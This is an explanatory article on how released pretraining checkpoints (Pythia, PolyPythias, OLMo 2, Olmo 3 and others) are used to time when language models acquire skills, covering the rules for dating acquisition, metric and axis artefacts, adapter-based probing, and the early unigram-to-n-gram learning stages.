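# When language models acquire skills during pretraining: evidence from released checkpoints

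## What a training checkpoint is and which models have them

A language model learns most of its skills in pretraining, a long run in which software feeds it text and adjusts its weights so that it predicts the text better. The weights are the numbers that determine the model's output, and a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one point in the run. Developers save checkpoints so that they can resume after a crash, but most publish only the final one. A few publish the whole series, which lets anyone load the model as it was after 1% or 50% of its training and test what it could do.

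Researchers want these copies so they can see when a model acquires each skill, and whether it does so suddenly or gradually. During pretraining, a model's average prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve, yet some skills seem to appear within a short stretch, with the model failing a test at one checkpoint and passing it a few checkpoints later. Researchers can time these changes only as precisely as the spacing between checkpoints allows, so it matters which developers saved checkpoints, how often, and how early in training.

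### What happens during pretraining

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that does come next is called the surprisal of that token. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half means a surprisal of 0.69, and a probability of one in a thousand means 6.9. The training loss is the average surprisal over N tokens:

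loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given all the tokens before it)

A model that has learned nothing, and spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, has a loss of about 10.8.

Because the loss is an average over tokens, its curve can stay smooth even when a model acquires a skill suddenly. Suppose a skill helps with one token in a thousand and cuts the surprisal of those tokens by 3. Learning it all at once would lower the loss by 0.003, which nobody would notice on a plot. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence about any particular skill.

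In each training step, the software computes the loss on a batch of text and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that loss. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment, and developers vary it on a schedule. It rises over the first steps (the warm-up) and then falls, often along a cosine curve, to a small fraction of its peak. Lowering it near the end of training is called annealing. Annealing can raise test scores by itself, which makes late gains harder to interpret. Training runs also vary randomly with the seed, a number that determines the initial weights and, in some studies, the order of the data.

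Nearly all the models in this research are transformers, whose layers each contain several attention heads. An attention head determines which other tokens each position in the text draws information from. A model with 70 million parameters (individual weights) may have 6 layers with 8 heads each, and one with 12 billion may have 36 layers with 40 heads each. Some skills depend heavily on a handful of heads, and researchers can look for those heads in each checkpoint as well as test the model's output.

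Google's BERT, from 2018, is a masked model, trained to recover hidden tokens in a passage from the text on both sides. Its attention heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and it is trained to predict only at the hidden positions, whereas a next-token model is trained to predict at every position. The number of steps or tokens at which a skill appears in a BERT run therefore does not carry over to a next-token model.

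### Pythia and the runs that copy it

For a long time, researchers had few checkpoints to test. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) counted the checkpoints for the model with the fewest in each public model family of the time. GPT-2 and T5 had one, OPT had two, BLOOM had eight and GPT-Neo had thirty. The Pythia suite, which they built at the research group EleutherAI, has 154 per model.

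The Pythia models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each trained for 143,000 steps on batches of 2,097,152 tokens, or about 300 billion tokens in total. The team saved the weights at step 0, before any training, then at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and after that every 1,000 steps. Eleven of each model's checkpoints therefore come from the first 512 steps, which cover about 1.1 billion tokens, or a third of one per cent of training. Much of the work on timing uses Pythia because of these early checkpoints.

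All eight sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. At step 5,000, the smallest and largest models have been trained on the same 10.5 billion tokens, so a difference between them cannot come from the data. Size may not be the only cause, however, because the peak learning rate also falls with size, from 0.001 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.00012 for the 12-billion-parameter one. A model that makes smaller updates might reach the same skill later.

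The training text is the Pile, a public collection of English documents, and a tool that comes with the suite reproduces the contents of every batch. If a model can reproduce a fact at step 40,000, a researcher can check how often that fact had appeared in training by then. Researchers can also rerun part of the training with altered data. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones and measured the effect on gender bias. A second copy of the suite was trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. That version has only 207 billion tokens, so those models begin a second pass through it at around step 99,000, and researchers can compare checkpoints from before and after that point to see the effect of repetition.

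Pythia's main weakness is that each size had only one run on each version of the data, so the step at which a skill appears might depend on the model's size or on the random seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), saved at the same steps, for about 7,000 more checkpoints. The seeds change both the initial weights and how documents are grouped into batches, so two runs at the same step have been trained on different text, and a difference between them can come from either source. Nothing comparable exists for the larger Pythia models, so any estimate of when the 12-billion-parameter model acquires a skill rests on very few runs.

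Van der Wal and colleagues describe two earlier multi-seed releases. The MultiBERTs are 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, with 28 intermediate checkpoints for five of the runs. A set of ten GPT-2 runs from 2021 covers two model sizes, with 600 checkpoints per run. The MultiBERTs remain useful for questions about masked models, but they come in only one size.

### OLMo and the longer runs

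A training run of 300 billion tokens is short by current standards. The longest fully public runs with many checkpoints include those of the OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases with their data and training code. *OLMo* (2024) introduced models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, each with more than 500 checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart. It also provided the training corpus, Dolma, and tools for recovering the order of the data during training.

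The OLMo 2 models trained in two stages, as earlier OLMo models from Ai2 had. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*) first trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 3.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. They then trained it on selected web pages, academic text and synthetic mathematics problems in a shorter stage called mid-training, during which the learning rate fell linearly to zero. They ran this stage three times on 50 billion tokens each, in different data orders, and averaged the three sets of weights. The 13-billion and 32-billion models had a larger mid-training stage, with four runs averaged. Because of the averaging, no single run passed through the final weights. If a final OLMo 2 model does better than the last checkpoint of its first stage, the gain may come from the new data, the falling learning rate or the averaging, and the two scores alone are not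 enough to determine which.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept this design in *Olmo 3* and added a third stage of training on long documents. Their 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in the first stage, 100 billion in mid-training and 50 billion in the long-document stage. They released the intermediate checkpoints from every stage and the data.

The table compares the main suites. The token counts for the earliest checkpoints are the number of steps multiplied by the batch size.

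| Suite | Training tokens | Tokens per step | Public checkpoints | Earliest after step 0 | Learning-rate schedule | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 8 sizes, 70M–12B | 300 billion | 2.1 million | 0, 1, 2, 4 … 512, then every 1,000 steps | step 1 (2.1 million tokens) | warm-up, then cosine | public, batches reproducible |
| PolyPythias, 5 sizes, 14M–410M, 10 seeds | 300 billion | 2.1 million | as Pythia | step 1 (2.1 million tokens) | as Pythia | public, with the shuffled data for each seed |
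| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion, then 3 runs of 50 billion | 4.2 million | at least every 1,000 steps | step 150 (0.6 billion tokens) | cosine planned for 5 trillion tokens, cut short; then linear to zero | public |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion, then 100 billion and 50 billion | 4.2 million | all that the developer saved, in three stages | step 1,000 (4.2 billion tokens) | first stage: cosine, second half stretched to fit the data | public |
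| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion, then 100 billion (2 runs) and 100 billion | 8.4 million | all that the developer saved, in three stages | none before step 1,000 (8.4 billion tokens) | first stage: cosine, cut short | public |

### Other suites, including those of 2026

LLM360, an open-model project of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, released two 7-billion-parameter models that differ mainly in their training data. It trained Amber largely on ordinary text and Crystal on a mixture with much more code. Researchers can compare the two to study whether training data affects when a model acquires a skill. The project later released K2-V2, which has 70 billion parameters. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, reports that K2-V2 has 12 trillion pretraining tokens, open data and several checkpoints from various stages of training.

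A suite from August 2025 is better suited to questions about data. For *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*, Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters on eight different public datasets, for 50 billion, 300 billion or 1 trillion tokens, and released all the intermediate weights. According to OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European consortium that took part, the runs used a constant learning rate. A gain in the middle of such a run therefore cannot come from a falling learning rate, which is a common source of confusion.

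The largest 2026 release of this kind is K2 Horizon, a set of six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters from MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM). LLM Reference's *K2 Horizon Models by MBZUAI* (2026) dates the release to 3 September. The model card for the 7-billion-parameter version, IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, lists intermediate checkpoints among the released files. IFM only promised checkpoints for the 375-billion-parameter flagship in *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*. OpenEuroLLM published checkpoints of Prelude, a 9-billion-parameter model, while its 10-trillion-token training run was still under way.

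A model with many released checkpoints may still not have a usable series. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) examined 40 BLOOM checkpoints and found that 10 were byte-for-byte duplicates under different step labels. The study discarded both checkpoints in each pair because nobody could tell which label was right.

### Dense early or trained long

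No suite in the table combines checkpoints as early as Pythia's with training runs as long as OLMo's. OLMo 2 7B was trained on over 13 times as many tokens as any Pythia model, and Olmo 3 7B on about 20 times as many. But the first trained checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B comes after 4.2 billion tokens, when the model has already changed a good deal.

Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*. They used about thirty hand-made cases to track whether models prefer correct word forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". In Pythia, the preference started to develop by about 100 million tokens, near step 48, and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. They could not look for the same onset in Olmo 3 because it has no checkpoints that early. Their OLMo 2 curves, which they started at step 1,000, show two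 phases instead of the three seen in Pythia, most likely because the first phase happened before that step.

OLMo 2 7B has a somewhat earlier checkpoint than the ones sampled in that study. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, used a checkpoint from step 150, after roughly 0.6 billion tokens. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) puts the first available checkpoint at 1 billion tokens. This is probably the same file, since Ai2 labels its files in whole billions. Even this checkpoint is well past the point where Pythia's word forms began to improve.

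He and colleagues studied the matrix that turns a model's internal state into scores for each token, and they needed good checkpoint coverage around step 1,000. They considered nine other public suites but used none of them. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes at 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3's checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart.

Pythia also has few checkpoints during a period of rapid change. In the three Pythia models that He and colleagues studied, that matrix reorganized most between step 512 and about step 1,600, and van der Wal and colleagues found that answers to multiple-choice questions stop being random at around step 1,000. The only checkpoints for this period are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so a skill that took 400 steps to develop could do so entirely between two checkpoints and appear to emerge suddenly.

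Ai2 later tried to fill the gap in its own series with *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*. Ai2 restarted its 1-billion-parameter model from the original step 0 and saved the weights every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps, or about 78 billion tokens. The first trained checkpoint still comes after 2.1 billion tokens. Large training runs are not exactly repeatable, even from the same starting weights, so the new checkpoints do not belong to the run that produced the official model. Both series include steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so users can compare them at those points.

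Studies that pool several suites are limited to the coarsest checkpoint spacing among them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) combined nine models from OLMo 2, OLMo 3, LLM360 and Pythia, and took about 20 checkpoints from each within the first trillion tokens. These checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart, so all of Pythia's doubling steps fall within the first gap. Such a comparison can show the order in which slower skills appear across model families, but not what happens in the first few billion tokens.

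Checkpoints from two runs can be matched by token count, step, fraction of training completed, or position in the learning rate schedule, and each measure can give a different match. After 2.1 billion tokens, a Pythia model is at step 1,000 and has completed 0.7% of its training. OLMo 2 7B is at step 500, has completed 0.05%, and is still in warm-up, at a quarter of its peak learning rate. After 300 billion tokens, Pythia has reached the end of its schedule, while the learning rate of OLMo 2 7B is at 99% of its peak. Two models can therefore acquire a skill at the same token count but at very different points by every other measure, so anyone who claims that the timing "agrees" has to specify the measure.

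## How researchers decide when a skill appeared and how fast

To say when a model acquired a skill, researchers test every checkpoint and use a rule to pick one point from the scores, called the acquisition point. The several rules in use can give points tens of thousands of steps apart for the same scores. Whether the change looks sudden depends on other choices, such as the metric, the axis of the plot and the spacing of the checkpoints.

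### Four rules on one curve

Imagine a model A that trains for 143,000 steps, as the Pythia models do, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The test is multiple choice with four options, so A starts at 0.25 by guessing, and its accuracy then rises smoothly to 0.90:

accuracy at step t = 0.25 + 0.65 / (1 + exp(−(t − 40,000) / 10,000))

The simplest rule is an absolute threshold, which picks the first checkpoint that reaches a fixed score. With a threshold of 0.8, A acquires the skill at step 58,000. A relative threshold is a share of the model's own best score. A's best score is 0.90, so a threshold of half that is 0.45, which A reaches at step 32,000. Researchers can also fit an S-curve to the scores and use its midpoint, halfway between the floor and the ceiling. A's scores already lie on an S-curve, so the midpoint is exactly step 40,000.

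The remaining rule looks for the point where the curve bends upwards most sharply. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, wrote it as:

break(f, Δ) = argmax over t of [f(t+Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t−Δ)]

Here f(t) is the score at step t, and Δ is a number of steps that the researcher chooses. The formula finds the step where the gain over the next Δ steps most exceeds the gain over the previous Δ steps. With Δ = 1,000, A's break comes at step 27,000, when its accuracy is only 0.39. With Δ = 20,000, the break comes at step 23,000.

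The table adds a weaker model, B, which improves at the same time as A but levels off at 0.60.

| Rule | Model A (ends at 0.90) | Model B (ends at 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest acceleration, Δ = 1,000 | step 27,000 | step 27,000 |
| Half of best score | step 32,000 | step 23,000 |
| Midpoint of S-curve | step 40,000 | step 40,000 |
| Accuracy of 0.8 | step 58,000 | never |

The dates for model A span 31,000 steps, or 65 billion tokens at Pythia's batch size, even though the curve has no noise.

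Under the relative threshold, B seems to learn the skill 9,000 steps before A, although A is ahead at every checkpoint after the start. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* raises this objection, and the order of skills was much less consistent across its models under relative thresholds than under absolute ones. Later training can also change relative dates. If annealing raised A's final score to 1.00, A's date would move from step 32,000 to step 36,000, even though its earlier performance was unchanged.

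Absolute thresholds avoid both problems, but they give no date for a model that stops just short, and a model can reach them early through a lucky score. Some tasks in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* have only 10 questions. A model that gets 70% of such questions right in the long run has about a 15% chance of scoring 9 or 10 on a random set of ten. One variant in that study therefore requires a model to meet the threshold at three checkpoints in a row.

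The break formula needs no threshold, but it returns a date for any curve, however gradual. The date marks where the curve bent most, even if it bent only slightly. The formula finds a "break" for A, for example, although the middle 80% of A's improvement takes about 44,000 steps, or 31% of training, which few people would call abrupt. For a score that falls, such as the loss, the formula also needs a change of sign, or it will mark where the drop levels off instead of where it begins.

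Some studies date a single prediction instead of an average score. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia models one prompt per task and looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the most probable one. They used single prompts because the timing varied slightly between prompts, which would make a date based on an average less precise. They also assumed, and checked, that a model that gets the answer right continues to do so at later checkpoints. This allowed them to use a binary search, which takes about eight tests instead of one for each of the 154 checkpoints.

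### How the metric creates or hides a jump

Suppose an answer is five tokens long and the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only when all five are right, so the score is the per-token accuracy raised to the fifth power.

| Per-token accuracy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on five tokens | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.59 |

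If per-token accuracy improves by the same amount in each quarter of this stretch, almost half of the gain in exact match comes in the last quarter. With ten tokens, it would be more than two thirds. The model improves steadily, but exact match makes the improvement look late and steep. The effect is often weaker in practice because real tokens are not independent: a model that gets the start of a word right will usually finish it. It still matters for *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, which scores all its tasks by exact match. Some of these tasks involve spelling a word backwards, and the models mostly stayed at zero on them throughout training. A model that gets most of the letters right scores zero, the same as one that has learned nothing about reversal.

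Accuracy can also hide a jump. If the probability of the correct token rises from 0.001 to 0.3 while a wrong token stays at 0.4, accuracy remains zero, even though the surprisal of the correct token falls from 6.9 to 1.2.

Thresholds like these led some researchers to suspect that sudden acquisition is mostly an artefact of scoring. Chen and colleagues cite Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) as finding that many abrupt improvements disappear when researchers replace accuracy with a continuous metric. Chen and colleagues tested this on a transition in BERT in which attention heads come to link words to their grammatical neighbours. They replaced their original measure, how often a head gave its highest attention to the correct word, with the amount of attention on that word. In their test of whether the model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, they replaced a right-or-wrong score with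 the correct option's share of the probability. The transitions in both attention and grammar remained clear, so scoring artefacts do not account for every jump.

Baherwani and colleagues also found that the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints. This rules out an artefact of scoring only whether the correct token is the most probable one. It is weaker evidence against artefacts in general, because one continuous metric can jump while another changes steadily. For example, if surprisal falls from 7 to 0 by one unit per checkpoint, the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.05 over the first four checkpoints and from 0.05 to 1 over the next three. A jump in probability is more convincing when surprisal also drops suddenly.

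### The axis and the gaps between checkpoints

A rise between steps 1,000 and 10,000 takes up 6% of a linear axis covering Pythia's 143,000 training steps. It takes up 19% of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, and 46% of one that starts at step 1,000, as many plots do. The last 43,000 steps take up 30% of the linear axis but 3% of the logarithmic axis that starts at step 1. A logarithmic plot can therefore make a skill that develops slowly near the end of training look sudden, and one that develops quickly near the start look gradual.

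A threshold gives the same date for a skill whether training time is plotted on a linear or a logarithmic axis, but the point of greatest acceleration depends on the axis. Switching from a linear to a logarithmic axis moves model A's sharpest bend from step 27,000 to about step 34,000.

Steps may also be a poor measure of how much a model has changed, because the optimizer can make larger updates at some times than at others. Chen and colleagues checked whether their BERT transition was only a burst of large updates. They replotted it against the size of the weights, the weights' distance from their starting point, and the length of the path the weights had taken, and the transition was abrupt in all three plots. They had to approximate the path length by adding up the straight-line distances between saved checkpoints.

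Changing the axis cannot recover what happened between two checkpoints. If checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart, two skills that appear within the same gap get the same date, and researchers can't tell which came first. In Pythia, that gap would be about 9,500 steps, long enough to contain the whole rise in the example above.

Chen and colleagues looked for grammatical attention heads in the MultiBERTs training runs and found that they had already formed within the first 20,000 steps. These released checkpoints were also too far apart to date the change, so the team used their own training runs. Baherwani and colleagues date a skill to the midpoint between the last checkpoint that fails and the first that succeeds. For most of Pythia's training, that leaves an error of up to 500 steps either way, or about a billion tokens.

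### What an average hides

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model learns each one in a single training step, at even intervals over 100,000 steps. Its average accuracy rises in almost a straight line, even though it learned every question abruptly.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that the loss curve in real training is often a sum of separate jumps, and they built a method to find them. Predicting one token may require several skills learned at different times, so even a single token's loss curve may combine several jumps. Grouping tokens whose loss curves have the same shape would not separate those jumps. Their method, POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), therefore splits each token's loss further, by directions in the space of the model's weights.

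Between two checkpoints the weights move a certain distance along each direction b. The method estimates how much of the change in a token's loss comes from that movement:

change along b ≈ (slope of the token's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

A smaller correction accounts for the curvature of the loss. The team chose the directions by taking checkpoints at regular intervals and finding the direction in which the loss curved most at each one, among those at right angles to the earlier directions. They dropped directions along which the loss rose overall. For each remaining direction, they added up every token's changes over time, grouped tokens with similar curves, and looked for what the tokens in each group had in common. They count a group as a hidden breakthrough if its break, as measured by the acceleration formula, comes on average after the ordinary loss curve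 has flattened.

They first tried this on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They knew which skills to look for, such as handling each digit position and carrying a one. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but not the carries. In the best group, only 51% of tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. None of the groups from the ordinary loss had a hidden breakthrough, compared with 36% of the POLCA groups.

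Then they trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens that they could describe with one or two parts of speech. One group was "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Several groups changed suddenly along their direction while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. Groups based on the ordinary loss showed sudden changes only very early in training.

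The results support the claim that a smooth average can hide structured learning, but it is less clear whether they show sudden gains in ability. The jump is in one component of a token's loss. If the token's total loss stays smooth, another component must offset the jump, and the model's prediction did not suddenly improve. In the English model, pairs of groups do move in opposite directions. The results also depend heavily on the choice of directions. With random directions, the best carry group was still 90% carries, but only 3% of groups had hidden breakthroughs. Kangaslahti and colleagues also print the acceleration formula without changing its sign for the loss. If they ran it that way, some of their dates mark the end of a fall in loss, which would make late breaks more common.

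The Wikipedia run was also small, covering about 115 million tokens, which a Pythia model processes in 55 steps. The method needs frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations, and the team names both as obstacles to using it on larger models.

### Prompts, adapters and what a model could already do

All the rules so far assume that a model with a skill will show it on the test. But a model at an early checkpoint may be able to do a task and still fail because it does not follow the prompt. Researchers can work around this by briefly fine-tuning each checkpoint before testing it, usually by training an adapter (a small set of extra parameters) while the model's own weights stay fixed.

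Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, compared three ways of getting a behaviour out of the same checkpoints. The first was to put two worked examples in the prompt. The second was to train a "shift adapter", which adds one vector per layer, the same for every input. The third was to train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small matrix to each of the model's weight matrices, so its effect can vary with the input. One set of behaviours was answering in a language with its own non-Latin script, such as Thai. They trained the adapters on 160 questions, using a finished chat model's answers as the target. A checkpoint passed if it used the right script in most of its answers to 40 new questions.

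The table gives the number of scripts that each method produced. Ranges cover repeated runs and, in the last row, several checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Two examples in the prompt | Shift adapter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, 1 billion tokens | 0 of 42 | 0–2 | 38–39 |
| OLMo 2 7B, 1 billion tokens | 0 of 42 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 7B, 9 billion tokens | 16 of 42 | 5–6 | 40–41 |
| Pythia 12B, 2.1 billion tokens | 0 of 40 | 0 | 39–40 |
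| Pythia 12B, 170 billion tokens and later | 24–37 of 40 | 32–39 | 39–40 |

At step 1,000 of Pythia 12B's training, a researcher using prompts would find none of these behaviours, while one using a LoRA would find nearly all of them. The test is lenient because it checks an answer's script and rejects very short or repetitive answers, but doesn't check whether the answer is correct.

The same thing happens on ordinary benchmarks such as HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. After 449 billion tokens, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.28 without an adapter, barely above the 0.26 it would get by always giving the most common answer. It scored 0.71 with a shift adapter and 0.75 with a LoRA. The finished base model scored only 0.44 without an adapter. If the threshold is 0.5, the model never acquires this skill in pretraining when tested without an adapter, but has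 it by 449 billion tokens when tested with either one.

An adapter can teach a model a skill as well as reveal one it already has, so it may not show when the skill first appeared. Gröger and colleagues looked for signs of teaching by splitting what the LoRA adds into its average over all inputs and the part that varies with the input. In OLMo 2 7B at 105 billion tokens, the average alone produced 37 to 40 of the 42 scripts. They take this to mean that the model already had the ability and needed only the same adjustment for every input. At 9 billion tokens, the average alone produced none, while the full LoRA produced at least 40. They interpret this as the LoRA supplying something the model still lacked.

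A separate experiment with finished models supports the same conclusion. The models had to count the vowels in a list of made-up words and give the remainder after dividing by three, a task where guessing scores 0.33. A linear readout of the models' internal states could not recover the answer, so the models did not seem to represent it in any simple form. A larger LoRA still scored 0.55 on one model and 0.52 on another, while the shift adapter stayed close to chance.

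The shift adapter is a more conservative test, but it can also add information. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on tables of arbitrary pairs, which no model could have learned in pretraining, and the adapters stored about 200 entries. Shift adapters can also fail where a prompt works, as they did for most of the scripts that OLMo 2 7B produced from prompts at 9 billion tokens.

If a model does a task from a prompt, it has the skill by that checkpoint, but a failure does not show that the skill is missing. So a date from prompting is best read as the latest possible date. Success after fine-tuning with LoRA shows that the model can learn the task from a few examples, which is a different property and may appear much earlier.

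## The first predictions: word frequencies and short word sequences

An untrained language model gives every token roughly the same probability of coming next. Early in training it learns how common each token is. Its predictions then start to depend on the previous token, and later on the previous two, three or four. Researchers call these the unigram, bigram and trigram stages, and so on, because an n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens or words.

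The stages are visible in the text that early checkpoints produce. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters and used the checkpoints to continue 100 passages. At step 0, the output was a random string of words. At step 100, 99.8% of the output tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first", and by step 10,000 most of them were coherent sentences. The sampling setting exaggerates the early stages somewhat because it favours tokens that are already probable.

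*A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) points out that word frequencies are the best prediction available to a model that cannot yet use context, which makes them a natural first thing to learn.

### One sentence at each stage

The table shows how probable "park" is in the sentence "The children played in the park" as the prediction uses more of the words before it. The example assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 words and an invented training corpus of 10 million words.

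| Prediction based on | Occurrences in corpus | Followed by (or equal to) "park" | Probability of "park" | Surprisal | Most probable word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (untrained) | – | – | 0.00002 | 10.8 | none |
| word frequency (unigram) | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 9.2 | "the" |
| "the" (bigram) | 600,000 | 600 | 0.001 | 6.9 | "first" |
| "in the" (trigram) | 60,000 | 300 | 0.005 | 5.3 | "world" |
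| "played in the" (4-gram) | 200 | 20 | 0.10 | 2.3 | "final" |
| "children played in the" (5-gram) | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.9 | "park" |

The unigram prediction correctly ranks "park" as more common than most words, but its top guess is "the", which would repeat the previous word. The bigram prediction avoids this by favouring words that can follow "the". The trigram prediction is "world", because "in the world" is a common phrase, but it has nothing to do with playing. Once the context includes "played", the top guess is at least something people play in, and adding "children" makes a park more likely than a cup final.

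Learning frequencies makes some predictions worse. A word that occurs 50 times in this corpus has a surprisal of 12.2 at the unigram stage, compared with 10.8 before training. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found the same effect in a real model, an LSTM (an older, recurrent type of network). Early in training, the surprisal of "lollipop" moved towards the value implied by its frequency, even though that value was worse than chance. This is good evidence that the model was fitting frequencies, because a general improvement in prediction would not explain it. GPT-2, BERT and a second LSTM also moved towards the unigram and then the bigram distribution, before moving away from both.

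### Three predictors and 1,418 checkpoints

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) is the broadest test of this progression. It covers 1,418 checkpoints, roughly three quarters of them from Pythia and PolyPythias models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The rest are from GPT-2 models of two sizes and from 18 models that the team trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

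Those 18 models let the team compare three architectures. Six were transformers, six used Mamba and six used RWKV. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using ordinary attention heads. All 18 models had 130 to 169 million parameters and trained for 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, on the same text in matching order.

The test set had more than 110,000 English words, each in a sentence that appeared in neither training corpus, with at least four words before it. For every checkpoint, the team recorded the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word. They then tried to reproduce those values from three simple heuristics:

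- **Frequency** is the word's unigram probability in the training corpus.
- **5-gram probability** depends on the four words before it. If the full sequence never occurs in the corpus, the method multiplies the 4-gram estimate by 0.4, and it backs off further if necessary. In the invented corpus, suppose "meadow" never follows "children played in the" but follows "played in the" once. Its estimate is then 0.4 × 1/200 = 0.002.
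- **Semantic similarity** compares the word's meaning with that of the preceding words. It is the cosine similarity between the word's vector and the average of their vectors, taken from fastText, a tool that gives similar vectors to words used in similar ways.

For each model at each step, they fitted a linear regression:

ln p(word) = a + b₁ × ln(frequency) + b₂ × ln(5-gram probability) + b₃ × similarity + error

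The team rescaled every variable to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the coefficients are comparable. Each coefficient measures the effect of one heuristic with the other two held constant, which matters because the heuristics overlap. The regressions fit 39,474 other words almost as well as the 77,999 words used to estimate them.

The paper reports that the heuristics explain "up to 98% of the variance" in the log-probabilities a model assigns to words. This figure is the regression's R², which measures how closely the formula matches the model's output. The match can be close because the model predicts badly. The highest R² ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 depending on the model, and occurred when frequency had its strongest effect, while the model was still doing something very simple. The regression covers only the word that came next in the text, so it does not test the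 probabilities the model gave to other words.

After that peak the fit dropped sharply. It then levelled off in models with fewer than about 500 million parameters and weakened most in the largest ones. It was below 0.5 only at the start of training, up to step 128 in the 14-million-parameter Pythia, step 64 in the 31-million-parameter one and step 32 in all the others. In the largest Pythia models, the fit declined late in training as they began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks, so they were probably using cues that the three heuristics leave out.

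Michaelov and colleagues divide training into three phases. In the first, the frequency coefficient rises sharply from about zero, the similarity coefficient also rises, and the 5-gram coefficient dips slightly below zero. In the second, the frequency coefficient falls while the 5-gram coefficient rises. In the third, all the coefficients settle. Larger models end with a smaller frequency coefficient and a larger 5-gram coefficient.

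The order was the same in every model. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of the team's own 18 models correlated at 0.93 or more, even between architectures. Swapping the n-gram counts of one training corpus for those of the other also made little difference. This strongly supports the claim that the order comes from next-word prediction itself and not from the transformer. But the evidence from Mamba and RWKV covers only small models trained on up to 2 billion tokens. The paper also suggests that any model trained this way must pass through the n-gram stages, a stronger claim that Michaelov and colleagues leave as an open question in a conference poster.

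### When the stages happen and how they overlap

The paper shows the phases as curves but doesn't give step numbers for their boundaries. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) give step ranges for the same Pythia models. They generated artificial text from the unigram and bigram frequencies of the Pile, then measured each checkpoint's loss on it. A checkpoint that predicts from bigram frequencies should have low loss on the bigram text, because that text has no other structure.

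| Event | Model | Step | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is nearly all "the", commas and full stops | GPT-2 124M | 100 | 3.3 million |
| Closest match to word frequencies, followed by 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-grams in order | GPT-2 124M | about 1,000, then later | 33 million, then later |
| The three heuristics explain at least half the variance | Pythia 70M and larger | by 64 | 134 million |
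| Lowest early loss on unigram text, then on bigram text | Pythia 14M–12B | 64–256 | 134–537 million |
| Loss on both texts stops rising again | Pythia 14M–12B | about 1,000 | 2.1 billion |

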